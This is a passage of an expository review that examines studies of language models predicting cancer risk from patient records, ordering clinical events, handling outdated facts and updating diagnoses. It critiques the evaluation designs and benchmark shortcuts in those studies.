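Patients generate more records as a diagnosis approaches. *General practice consultations, diagnostic investigations, and prescriptions* (Guldbrandt, Møller and colleagues, 2016) compared 34,017 Danish lung cancer patients with ten times as many similar people. From twelve months to one month before diagnosis, 13.0% of the patients had two or more X-rays, compared with 3.3% of the others. According to *Pre-diagnostic primary care consultations and imaging*, healthcare use starts to rise four to six months before a lung cancer diagnosis.

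If half of a patient's entries fall in the final year, a model that picked entries at random would also take about half of its citations from that year, and a plot of their dates would show the same recent peak. In the Traj-Evolve data, the model typically made its prediction about six months before diagnosis, so some of the rise in healthcare use came too late to appear in the record. But every patient was having a scan at the time of the prediction, and other appointments and tests tend to cluster around a scan.

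The plot shows dates for the events in the shared memory and in the final list, but it needs a third line showing dates for all the entries in the record. Dividing the number of cited events in each period by the number recorded would show whether the model really favours recent evidence. Researchers could also change the date of a single finding from last month to four years ago and see whether the score changes. Some studies already check for this kind of problem. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, for example, notes that sicker patients have more tests and measures how much the pattern of testing contributes to its predictions.

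### One success and three missed cancers

The appendices to *Traj-CoA* are in some ways more informative than the themes. They describe, for example, an elderly woman with COPD, dementia and a history of smoking who had recently gone to an emergency room with chest pain and shortness of breath. Traj-CoA rated her lung cancer risk 8 out of 10, and she did have the disease.

Her list has eight events, but it includes her age twice and her COPD twice, although the instructions prohibit duplicates. The system also describes the COPD diagnosis as "confirmed" by an X-ray report, whereas doctors need a breathing test to confirm it. A theme count would record two clinically relevant mentions of COPD and miss the error. The justification mostly lists risk factors and symptoms. Hardly anything in it depends on the order of events or the speed of any change, so it would read much the same if someone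 shuffled the dates.

The researchers also reviewed the records of three patients with cancer whom the system had rated as low risk:

- A woman in her early seventies had smoked heavily and had COPD, a persistent cough and chest pain. Recent scans showed nothing suspicious and a pneumonia that was clearing up. Traj-CoA blamed her known illnesses and gave her 3 out of 10.
- A patient in their fifties who had never smoked had a chronic cough and, three years earlier, a small nodule. Later scans showed no new suspicious nodules. The score was 4.
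- A patient in their early seventies who had never smoked had asthma, a chronic cough and repeated exposure to fumes. Traj-CoA listed the fumes as relevant but gave a score of 2.

The researchers conclude that the system tends to rely too much on recent, reassuring scans and may underestimate risk in people who have never smoked. The first conclusion seems to conflict with their reading of the date plot, where they take the concentration on recent events as a sign of appropriate weighting. Both could be true, since a model might weigh recent symptoms well and recent scans badly, but the plot can't show this because it doesn't distinguish between types of event.

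Three cases chosen because the patients had cancer can't show whether the model gave clear scans too much weight. Many doctors would also have found those scans reassuring, and for most patients with clear scans they would have been right. In a fair test, the cases would include patients without cancer who had similar symptoms and clear scans, and clinicians would rate the model's reasoning before learning who had cancer.

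### What TrajOnco added

*TrajOnco* (Zeng, Kim and colleagues, April 2026) extended the method to 15 cancers. For each cancer, the study drew 500 cases and 500 controls, matched on age and sex, from Truveta, a company that pools records from more than 30 US health systems. It identified cases by diagnosis codes rather than a cancer registry. The records stopped a full year before diagnosis, which makes the task harder, and contained no clinical notes. The base model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. AUROC ranged from 0.64 for colorectal cancer to 0.80 for liver cancer.

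The researchers again analysed themes for patients with cancer. They found that patients with the same cancer had similar lists of events, as did patients with related cancers. They take this as a sign that the system captures something specific to each disease. But every prompt included the cancer's name and an instruction for workers to explain how each event might relate to it. Lists written for liver cancer would probably resemble each other even if none of the patients had it. Running the liver cancer prompt on patients with colorectal cancer would show how much of the similarity comes from the prompt rather than the patients.

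The accuracy check is more convincing. A medical doctor and a doctoral student in biomedical informatics compared 113 cited events from 30 patients with the original records. They judged 102 of them (90.27%) correct, with a kappa of 0.72 before they resolved their disagreements. This largely addresses the worry about recitation, because most of the events the model cited were in the record.

Of the 11 errors, six were interpretation errors. In one, the system called a glucose test "fasting" when the record didn't specify that. In others, it stated an uncertain finding too confidently. The other five were timing errors, typically because the system called an event "new" when it already appeared in an earlier entry. The design may contribute to this, since each worker sees only the latest events in the memory and relies on the summary for the rest. Calling an old finding new is a serious mistake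 when the task is to notice change, because a cough that began last month doesn't mean the same thing as one that has lasted ten years.

If errors fell at random, an accuracy of 90% per event, with nearly four events checked per patient, would mean that about a third of patients had at least one wrong event. The reviewers also checked only the events the system cited. They did not count important events it had missed or assess whether the cited ones justified the score.

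### Does the system need the older history?

Zeng, Kim and colleagues also ran something close to an evidence edit. They kept only the most recent part of each lung cancer record and varied how much they kept. AUROC rose from 0.614 with 2,000 tokens, covering half a year on average, to 0.789 with 256,000 tokens, covering 5.7 years. The system clearly benefits from older entries, which the plot of dates in the earlier paper could only suggest.

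The benefit of a longer record may have little to do with time. Even a model that ignored every date would do better with a longer record, because it would have more risk factors to use. Shuffling the dates while keeping all the entries would test whether timing matters. If AUROC stayed at 0.789 after the shuffle, the system would be using the history as an unordered list.

The patients with lung cancer also had longer records than the controls, covering a median of 4.7 years compared with 2.6, with more than twice as many tokens. A model could do fairly well by treating a long record as a sign of cancer. The researchers checked a related possibility by dividing patients into four groups by number of visits. AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.80 in every group, so the number of visits probably doesn't explain much of the result.

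### Better reasoning on paper, similar predictions

Zeng, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 compare TrajOnco's written reasoning for each patient with that of a single agent running on the same base model, and pick the better one. TrajOnco won on temporal reasoning 68% of the time and lost 23% of the time, and the rest were ties. Its lead on clinical reasoning was smaller, at 54% to 43%. GPT-5 judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, to reduce the effect of answer order.

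However, the judge, GPT-5, saw only the true diagnosis and the two outputs, not the patient's record. It could tell which output discussed change over time more fully, but not whether the dates or trends were right. A clinician given the same prompt couldn't have checked them either, so this problem is separate from whether LLM judges agree with clinicians. All the patients in this comparison also had cancer, and because the judge knew this, it could have favoured whichever output sounded more alarmed.

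The large gain in judged reasoning came with a small gain in AUROC, from 0.765 to 0.785, or 20 more correctly ranked pairs of patients in every 1,000. Gains of about this size appear in all three lung cancer tests:

| Test | Base model | Patients (cases) | Single agent | Chain of agents | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traj-CoA | MedGemma-27B | 300 (28) | 0.743 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| TrajOnco | GPT-4.1-mini | 1,000 (500) | 0.765 | 0.785 | 0.796 |
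| Traj-CoA, rerun for Traj-Evolve | GPT-OSS-20B | 1,000 (90) | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.755 |

Any one of these gains could be due to chance, but together the three suggest that the chain of agents helps slightly. XGBoost's ranking is harder to interpret because it used only medical codes, while the language models also had clinical notes in the first and third tests. In the second test, where none of the models had notes, XGBoost outperformed the language models.

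Several things could explain why the reasoning looked so much better but the predictions didn't. The single agent may have used the same evidence without writing it down, the judge may have rewarded longer and more detailed histories, or timing may add little to a prediction that depends mainly on stable facts such as smoking and COPD. A faster version of TrajOnco supports the idea that ratings of reasoning can change with little change in predictive accuracy. GPT-5 rated the faster version's clinical reasoning as worse than the original's, but its AUROC was almost the same, at 0.78 compared with 0.79.

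The records may also not contain enough information to do much better a year before diagnosis. XGBoost reached only 0.796, even with data on more than 337,000 other patients for training and validation. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini with larger models, including GPT-5, the predictions improved little. They attribute this to the chain of agents, which breaks the work into pieces that a small model can handle, but limited information in the records would produce the same result. GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and none of these papers includes tests of those models.

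A sensible explanation also does not guarantee a useful warning. Alipour, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot chain-of-agents framework predicts one-year lung cancer risk*, tested TrajOnco on 500 patients with lung cancer and 125,000 without, roughly the proportion in the full database. TrajOnco's AUROC rose to 0.871, probably because the groups were no longer matched by age, while XGBoost reached 0.925. At the chosen threshold, TrajOnco caught 77% of the cancers, but only 1.7% of the patients it flagged had lung cancer. It raised about 57 false alarms for every cancer it found, each with a written rationale that may cite genuine risk factors.

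Traj-Evolve was trained using correct predictions as a stand-in for good reasoning. Zeng, Thompson and colleagues had the system produce four attempts per patient, kept those whose risk score fitted the known outcome, and trained the agents on them. They also gave the manager agent examples of similar past patients. Together these changes raised AUROC from 0.814 to 0.860, and an LLM judge preferred the new system's reasoning 69% of the time. Attempts were selected only by their final score, so one with wrong dates would still have been kept if its cancer prediction was right, although the researchers describe the selected attempts as "logically sound". They acknowledge this limitation and suggest rewarding individual reasoning steps as well as the answer.

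## Can models get the order, dates and trends right?

The risk factors a model cites don't show whether it read the dates correctly, so researchers have built tests with direct questions about time. On these tests, models now at least a generation old could usually find a laboratory value from a given date. They were much worse at judging a trend over several visits, and the best of them put the symptoms in a short report in exactly the right order less than half the time. The models also sometimes presented outdated facts as current. Some of the tests are flawed, because a model can score well without following the timeline or because the reference answers are questionable.

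### Questions that need more than one date

Cui and colleagues built their benchmark, TIMER-Bench, by giving a language model a patient's record and having it write a question, an answer and the dates of the entries that support the answer. They kept only questions with evidence from several dates, such as a request to describe a child's growth between the ages of 9 and 11. Three clinicians reviewed 100 of the question-answer pairs and gave them average scores of 98 out of 100 for factual accuracy and 80 for the complexity of the temporal reasoning, so some questions are probably easier than intended.

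The dates also show which part of a record a question covers:

position = (date of evidence − first date in record) / (last date in record − first date in record)

The invented patient with diabetes has the low kidney result 1,561 days into a 1,704-day record (position 0.92), so a question about it would fall in the final quarter.

Most questions that clinicians write concern the later part of the record. Fleming, Lozano and colleagues (2023), in *MedAlign*, collected clinicians' instructions for real records, which span nearly 11 years on average. Cui and colleagues located the evidence for these instructions and found that 55.3% concerned the final quarter of the record and 29.5% the final 5%, or roughly the last six months. Most (71.3%) also required only looking something up. The instructions fairly reflect what clinicians want to know, but a model could get a decent score on MedAlign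 without reading most of the history. Questions written by language models favour the beginning and end of the record, so Cui and colleagues made a second version of TIMER-Bench with questions spread evenly over time.

GPT-4o-mini judges each response for correctness and completeness, and its scores correlated closely with clinicians' (0.94 and 0.89). The test uses dates to select questions, but the judge doesn't mark dates or order separately, so a response can fail because of a wrong drug or a wrong sequence.

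Cui and colleagues then trained two small models on 5,000 dated question-answer pairs written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table gives the percentage of responses that passed before and after this training:

| Model | TIMER-Bench, correct | TIMER-Bench, complete | MedAlign, correct | MedAlign, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.0 → 64.7 | 34.6 → 46.3 | 46.5 → 53.5 | 29.7 → 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.4 → 69.2 | 53.5 → 53.0 | 58.4 → 60.4 | 41.9 → 43.2 |

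The gains are less consistent across models than the paper claims. Qwen's changes are well within the reported margins of about five points, and one of them is negative. Qwen without the temporal training also beat Llama with it on all four measures, so choosing the better model helped more than training the weaker one. Both models are far behind the strongest models of late 2026.

The part of the record that the training questions came from also had little effect on accuracy. On the test with questions spread evenly across the record, a Llama model trained on evenly spread questions got 64.5% correct, compared with 63.7% for one trained mostly on recent events.

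One of the paper's examples shows that the marking can be loose. When asked about a patient's weight over the past year, the untrained Llama described a rise from 61.9 to 68 kg during 2021, although the record continued into 2023. The trained model compared 68 kg in December 2021 with 64 kg in January 2023 and correctly reported a fall. Cui and colleagues present this answer as keeping to the past year, but the measurements are 13 months apart. Most clinicians would accept the answer, although it would fail a strict test of intervals.

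### What a shortened history loses

*ClinTraceBench* (Wang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) uses a program rather than a language model to produce its reference answers. A language model first turned the records of 385 patients in MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, into conversations between patient and doctor, with a series for each patient. The program then computed the answers from the original data and linked each one to the event it came from. Human checkers agreed with 98.92% of the items they audited.

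The benchmark has nine tasks: looking up a laboratory value, classifying a trend, spotting a doctor's statement that links a finding to a diagnosis, tracing a diagnosis back to earlier evidence, detecting a contradiction, comparing patients, recalling a treatment, judging how a result changed after treatment, and declining to answer when the record is silent. Wang and colleagues ran them on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which newer models have since overtaken. They also varied how much of the history each model received. The ranges below cover the four models, in percent:

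| History supplied | Laboratory value on a date | Trend over 2–5 visits | Treatment recall | Declining to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 78–84 | 26–47 | 87–97 | 70–91 |
| Five visits found by search | 74–80 | 27–43 | 86–94 | 71–92 |
| Table of events | 89–92 | 21–41 | 51–69 | 44–66 |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 49–52 | 30–39 | 54–73 | 73–94 |
| 500-token summary | 35–36 | 26–34 | 35–51 | 74–94 |
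| Last visit only | 12–16 | 18–35 | 14–37 | 88–99 |

The trend scores are poor even with the full history. Sonnet 4.6 did best at 47%, and GPT-4o-mini did worse with the whole record (26%) than with no record at all (33%). When the models had a table of events, they found about 90% of single values but judged trends no better, so the main difficulty must come after they find the values. Some of the shortfall may also depend on the test's cutoff between "stable" and "changed", which clinicians could set differently.

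Summaries lost most of the individual values, as expected at 500 tokens, and also lost the connections between facts. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues added 19 sentences in which a doctor attributed a finding to a particular problem, before a model wrote the summary or extracted facts for a memory system. Afterwards, the models could recover at most one of the 19 links, although the laboratory result itself had usually survived. The sample is small, but the same loss could affect systems like Traj-CoA, in which each agent depends on an earlier agent's summary. A list that keeps "kidney filtration rate 27" and "metformin stopped" but omits the doctor's reason has lost part of the clinical logic.

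More history also has a cost. The models were better at declining unanswerable questions when they had only the last visit, probably because a long record offers more material from which to make up a plausible answer. (A model that always declined would score 100% on this task, so the score is useful only next to the others.)

Overall, searching for relevant visits scored within four points of supplying the full history and cost less. But real records are harder to search than these conversations because they repeat so much. Sahoo, Bharti and Sasidharan (2026), in *Temporal Evidence Allocation for Longitudinal Clinical Retrieval*, point out that cancer notes restate the main diagnosis repeatedly, while a recurrence may appear only once. A search that ranks passages by similarity to the question can fill up with copies of the diagnosis. They had GPT-5 use records from 20 cancer patients to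 date 11 milestones, such as the start of each treatment. It filled in 39% of the dates when the search took the 50 best matches for each query, and 54% when the search took matches from every three-month window. The second method also retrieved about ten times as much material, so the improvement may come from the extra material rather than from spreading the search over time.

### Putting events in order

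Doctors often have to work out the order of events from a description with few dates. *CRAFT* (He, Arif and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this with 3,166 reports of symptoms after COVID-19 vaccination from a US safety database. The model receives a report and a list of symptoms, and must sort the symptoms into groups from earliest to latest.

In one report, the reference order is insomnia, then a muscle disorder, then shingles, then memory impairment. GPT-4.1's first attempt put shingles and memory impairment in the same group. Under the strictest measure, exact match, this scores zero. A more forgiving measure, Kendall's tau-b, looks at every pair of symptoms:

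τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_ref) × (C + D + T_model))

Here C is the number of pairs in the right order and D the number in reverse order. T_ref is the number of pairs that share a group in the reference, and T_model is the number that share a group in the model's answer. Four symptoms make six pairs, and GPT-4.1 had five in the right order, none reversed and one sharing a group, so it scored 5 / √(5 × 6), or about 0.91. If it had placed memory impairment before shingles, it would have scored (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6), or about 0.67. A perfect order gives 1 and a complete reversal gives −1.

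The method from He and colleagues, also called CRAFT, has the model draft a timeline, check it against a short list of criteria and revise it up to three times. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the reference exactly in 37.1% of reports, GPT-4.1 in 35.6%, Llama-3.3-70B in 28.0% and MedGemma-27B in 20.9%. GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher than Claude on tau-b (0.58 to 0.55). Checking helped GPT-4.1 a lot but didn't help Claude, which matched the reference exactly in 37.8% of reports without it. All four models are well behind those of late 2026.

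The reference order is doubtful in places. GPT-4o mini drafted every timeline, and two annotators with a background in medical language processing reviewed the drafts and accepted 80% of them unchanged. In the shingles example, the abridged report dates the insomnia to 20 February 2021 and everything else only to "Feb2021". Nothing in the printed text shows that the muscle trouble came before the shingles or the shingles before the memory loss. The reference seems to follow the order in which the patient mentioned these problems. If so, GPT-4.1's first answer was arguably closer to the evidence than the "corrected" one, and some of the models' apparent failures may be reasonable readings of a vague report.

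A model can also put events in a plausible order because of its instructions rather than the patient's record. Sahoo and colleagues' prompt included ten rules about the order in which milestones should occur. Given the same evidence, GPT-5 put an average of 1% of the checkable pairs of milestones in the wrong order with the rules and 8% without them. "Wrong" means contrary to the rules, because the researchers had no expert timelines to compare with. Such rules would prevent some careless mistakes, but they might also lead a model to misreport the care of a patient who really was treated in an unusual order.

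### How a simple rule can pass a timeline test

*Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (Andrew, 2026) describes a shortcut in its own test. The test has 1,000 artificial notes, each describing a diagnosis and a treatment. A model must decide whether the diagnosis came first, the treatment came first or the two overlapped. Always guessing the most common answer would be right 35.4% of the time.

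A program had generated the notes from three templates, one for each answer. The template for overlapping events contained one day number, while the others contained two. The template for "treatment first" mentioned the treatment before the diagnosis. A rule that used only the order of mention and the count of day numbers reached an accuracy of 65.1%, and 99.6% on notes in the style of a structured admission form. Because the rule uses no medical knowledge and never compares two dates, a model that scored 65% on this test might have learned nothing about time.

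Andrew also tested whether models would decline to answer once the evidence was gone. BioClinicalBERT, a small older language model trained on clinical text, seemed to do this very well because it was reacting to a statement in the edited training and test notes that the information was missing. When Andrew added such a statement to otherwise unchanged notes, the share that BioClinicalBERT answered fell from 100% to 3.4%. After an editor removed the timing from 81 notes without saying so, BioClinicalBERT still answered all of them, and its accuracy fell from 93.8% to 59.3%, though more than half of these notes still contained indirect hints about the order. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, a larger and more general model, did better. The share of notes it answered fell from 75.6% to 27.7% when the timing could not be recovered.

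Other benchmarks have similar weaknesses. In ClinTraceBench's contradiction task, the right answer to 455 of the 495 questions is that the record contradicts itself, so always answering "yes" scores 91.9%, and no model beat that. *Detecting temporal clinical change in sequential chest radiography reports* (Erdağı, 2026) tested whether seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could compare findings in successive X-ray reports and classify each as new, improved, worsened, stable or resolved. GPT-4.1 did best, with 83.7% accuracy. But many of the labels came from radiologists' annotations, such as "worsened", that were also in the text given to the models, so a model could often have copied the answer. Even so, GPT-4.1 recognised only 54% of the new findings, which are the ones a doctor would least want to miss.

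### When a newer entry replaces an older one

A model can put every event in the right order and still be wrong about what is current. In *Information Extraction and Summarization for Neurovascular Consultations with GPT-4o*, the model produced mostly accurate medication lists, but in two cases it listed a drug as current although a report had marked it "to be stopped". *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* describes summaries that presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and old test results as if they came from the current visit. Adding worked examples to the prompt made these errors much less common but didn't eliminate them.

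Search makes supersession harder to handle because it usually selects passages that resemble the question, and a retracted diagnosis can still resemble it closely (*MedBeads*, 2026). *STALE* (2026), which tests how systems handle outdated memories outside medicine, includes a user who has moved from Seattle to Austin and then asks for resources in their Seattle neighbourhood. The memory system LightMem ranked the old Seattle entry first and the best Austin entry tenth. A doctor who asks "Is the metformin dose still right?" about the invented patient would create the same problem, because the wording implies that the patient still takes the drug.

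*Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system can tell when a new fact about a patient replaces an old one. The system, STAM, keeps current facts in one store and superseded or resolved facts in another. When a new entry arrives, a language model decides which older facts no longer hold and moves them to the second store, with a link to the replacement if there is one. On a set of artificial patient histories, STAM missed nearly half of the pairs in which one fact had replaced another, though it identified far more of them than fixed rules did (53.9% versus 28.6%).

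The effect on the final answers was smaller. GPT-5 answered 68% of questions about updated facts correctly with STAM and 66% when given as much of the raw record as would fit. For questions about the patient's current state, the figures were 66% and 62%. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, gained 8 and 6 points respectively. GPT-5, one of the strongest models of 2025, got about a third of these questions wrong with or without STAM. Haghifam and colleagues also cite an error analysis by the developers of MedCache, a similar system, in which outdated evidence was the most common type of error for seven of the eight systems tested.

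Some mistakes that look like outdated memory are actually omissions. In *When Evidence Changes*, Chu (2026) altered medication records from intensive care and tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In one experiment, the software withdrew a pharmacy record that belonged to another patient. Neither model listed the withdrawn drug in any of 288 attempts, but the software had already deleted the record, so this mainly shows that the deletion worked. In another experiment, a new version of an order doubled the dose of one drug. Both models gave the new dose for all 13 patients when they reread the current records, but for 8 or 9 when they used stored notes that the system had updated. In every failure, the notes contained the new dose but the model left it out. In most of these cases, the model had also omitted the drug before the change. None of the main tests in a follow-up run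 found a statistically significant difference.

Chu's records also make the task easier than it is in practice, because the software tracks which version is current. With the invented record, a model would have to infer that the November line about metformin is out of date.

The most realistic evidence comes from multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors treat over many years with one therapy after another. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, used real records from a Munich hospital, whose documents partly contradict one another. Experts agreed on reference answers to 469 questions about 100 patients. An open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers matched these answers about as often when it received the full record (75.8%) as when it searched the record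 repeatedly (75.7%).

The researchers then gave the model written instructions for handling each type of question, which raised its score with repeated search to 79.0%. An agent that also planned its searches and kept structured notes reached 80.1%. The agent scored 86.5% on simple lookups, 79.7% on questions that combined several dates or documents, and 66.9% on questions that applied clinical criteria to the whole history. For the ten patients with the longest records, it scored 76.9%, compared with 61.8% for the model given the full record. With Gemma 4 31B, however, repeated search without the instructions did slightly better than the agent.

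These results are broken down by difficulty and length, not by whether the documents conflict, so they don't give a success rate for supersession. In one run, the agent got 12.2% of the questions wrong, close to the 13.6% on which the experts had initially disagreed. But 58% of the agent's errors were clinically significant, compared with 19% of the experts' disagreements.

Models can also get a fact right at one point and wrong later. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) tests models at successive points in a patient's care, including the fairly recent Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2. The median model recovered only 22% of the evidence it had missed earlier and lost 38% of the evidence it had correctly identified. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2 did better than most on both measures. MedGemma-27B, the model used for Traj-CoA's original results, recovered the highest share of missed evidence, 51%, but lost 44% of what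 it had already found.

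## Do models revise their judgement as clinicians do when new information arrives?

Clinicians usually have to act before a patient's record is complete, so they form a provisional view and update it as results come in. Language models from 2024 and 2025 often overreacted to new findings. In emergency cases, their rankings of possible diagnoses matched physicians' rankings less closely than physicians' rankings matched each other. But one of these models and a newer Microsoft system named the right diagnosis more often than the doctors they were compared with.

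### How much should a test result change a probability?

Bayes' rule, used earlier for the growing nodule, gives the right size for an update. It is simplest in odds, the probability of having a disease divided by the probability of not having it:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a result is in people with the disease than in people without it. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, describe a 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a productive cough and worsening breathlessness. Using published research, they put her chance of pneumonia at 25–42% before a chest X-ray, and the likelihood ratio of a positive X-ray at 2.57. Starting from 25%:

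- Odds before the X-ray: 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33
- Odds after a positive X-ray: 0.33 × 2.57 = 0.86
- Probability after a positive X-ray: 0.86 / 1.86 = 46%

A negative X-ray has a likelihood ratio of 0.33 and would lower her chance of pneumonia to about 10%.

Morgan and colleagues gave this case and others to 553 US practitioners, about half of them doctors in training. The median estimate was 80% before the X-ray, 95% after a positive result and 50% after a negative one. The drop from 80% to 50% was about right, since it divides the odds by four and the evidence supports dividing them by three. The practitioners' main mistake was their initial estimate, which was so high that 72.5% would have prescribed antibiotics even after a negative X-ray. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* describes similar overestimates by 414 family doctors in Istanbul.

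Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, put the same cases to two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4, 100 times each. The median answers before and after a positive test imply how strongly each group treated the result. The table gives the number by which the odds were multiplied:

| Disease and test | Supported by evidence | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
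|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 2.6 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 13–33 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 19 |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 2.0–2.7 | 2.3 | 86 | 21 |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 9 | 51 | 26 | 16 |

In the heart case, o1-preview's estimate was almost exactly right, while GPT-4 and the clinicians treated a weak test as strong evidence. In the pneumonia and urine cases, o1-preview adjusted its estimates too far, and its error was larger than that of GPT-4 or the clinicians. The patient in the urine case had no pain or difficulty urinating, so a positive culture would probably mean harmless bacteria. Based on the evidence, his chance of infection was at most 8.3%, but o1-preview raised its estimate from 15% to 90%.

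Four cases are too few for a ranking, and the multipliers are rough because they come from medians. Morgan and colleagues instead calculated a ratio for each practitioner first, which gives a median of 44 for the mammogram and 9 for the urine culture. Both models are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. But the heart case shows that updating as clinicians do can differ from updating correctly, because a model that copied the clinicians there would overstate the evidence roughly eightfold or more. Clinicians can also underreact. Their median estimate for breast cancer was 5% both before and after a negative mammogram, and *Effect of Teaching Bayesian Methods* describes insufficient change as the usual error in earlier research.

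### The Script Concordance Test

Most of what a clinician learns about a patient has no published likelihood ratio. Medical educators therefore use the Script Concordance Test (SCT), which compares how a person revises a judgement with how experienced clinicians do. Each question gives a short case, a hypothesis and a new piece of information. The person answers with a number from −2 (the hypothesis is now much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change.

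For the invented patient with diabetes and a persistent cough, the hypothesis might be lung cancer. The new information might be that, a month before the cough began, the patient started an ACE inhibitor, a blood pressure drug that often causes a cough. A sensible answer would be −1, because the drug could explain the cough but doesn't rule out cancer.

Experts often disagree about such questions, so the test gives partial credit:

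credit = number of experts who chose the answer / number who chose the most popular answer

If 6 of 10 experts choose +1, 3 choose 0 and 1 chooses +2, those answers score 1, 0.5 and about 0.17. The answers −1 and −2, which no expert chose, score 0.

Under this rule, even an expert wouldn't usually score 100%. Someone whose answers varied as the panel's did would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.77, on this question. A score of 68% is therefore much better than it would be on an ordinary exam, and can only be fairly compared with the scores of clinicians who answered the same questions.

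McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *NEJM AI* with a benchmark known as SCT-Bench. It has 750 questions from ten international datasets, covering specialties from surgery to psychiatry. They tested ten language models and had results from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained doctors). PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives these scores:

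| Model | SCT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

Models matched or outperformed students on several of the ten datasets, but didn't reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. These models are all well behind those of late 2026. The questions are available for reruns, and *Medmarks (2026)*, a large collection of medical tests for language models, includes them.

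Jiang and colleagues note in their review that the models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. This could be a serious problem in a long patient record, where most entries are irrelevant to any given diagnosis. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of cancer and a model reads ten irrelevant entries, treating each as slight evidence for cancer with a likelihood ratio of 1.3. The odds rise by a factor of 1.3¹⁰, or about 14, and the probability reaches 42% without any real evidence.

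McCoy and colleagues suspect that training models to reason step by step makes them commit too strongly. The evidence is mixed. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study with four models, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5%, below GPT-4o's 63.6%. But another reasoning model, o3, ranked first in the later version. The models differ in many other ways, so the rankings can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

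### Following an emergency case step by step

Each question in SCT-Bench is independent and concerns a single hypothesis, but a doctor in an emergency department has to weigh several diagnoses and revise them repeatedly. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can do this, using 194 cases that physicians wrote from real emergency notes, each with three to five possible diagnoses. At every step, the model receives a new finding paired with one of the diagnoses, scores how the finding changes the likelihood of that diagnosis from −2 to +2, and ranks the whole list again.

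Two emergency physicians independently scored each step, and a third settled their disagreements. The 787 steps produced 2,555 annotations, counting the physicians' scores, reasons and final rankings. A weighted kappa measures how closely the models' individual updates agree with this consensus. It penalises larger disagreements more heavily, so when the consensus is +2, an answer of −2 is penalised four times as much as an answer of +1. A rank correlation compares the models' final rankings with the consensus rankings, where 1 means identical order.

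| | Updates (kappa) | Final ranking (correlation) | Correct diagnosis, findings in steps | Correct diagnosis, findings all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.691 | 0.610 | 65.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.677 | 0.634 | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.676 | 0.627 | 70.1% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.672 | 0.562 | 62.4% | 56.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.662 | 0.602 | 63.4% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.657 | 0.601 | 68.0% | 53.6% |
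| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 0.652 | 0.573 | 64.2% | 62.4% |
| Phi-4 | 0.538 | 0.443 | 49.5% | 53.1% |
| One physician against the other | – | 0.766 | – | – |

The models clearly have some skill at updating, and their results are hard to distinguish, except for those of the small Phi-4. The models' final rankings were further from the physicians' consensus than the two physicians' rankings were from each other. Updating is hard for people too, and the physicians gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time. Mehandru and colleagues don't report a weighted kappa for the physicians, so the first column has no human comparison. The newest model tested, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025 and is no longer among the best.

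Extended reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.2 Thinking did about as well as GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking tracked the physicians' rankings slightly but significantly worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models also differed greatly in how often they gave a non-zero update. Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking did so at 737 of the 787 steps, and GPT-5.2 Thinking at only 323. The tendency to avoid answering 0 that McCoy and colleagues found is therefore not common to all models.

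Mehandru and colleagues argue that the models have the medical knowledge but struggle to reason in sequence. They point out that accuracy improved a lot when the model also received physicians' explanations of each finding, reaching 88.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. But some explanations nearly reveal the answer, including one that describes pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, as the least likely diagnosis.

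The last two columns of the table also count against this argument. If reasoning in sequence were the main difficulty, models should do better when they receive all the findings at once, but seven of the eight did worse. This doesn't show that receiving findings gradually helps, because the instructions also differed. In the stepwise version, models had to write a short reason and a ranking at each step, while in the other they only named a diagnosis, and the extra writing may have helped.

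### Do models settle on one diagnosis too early?

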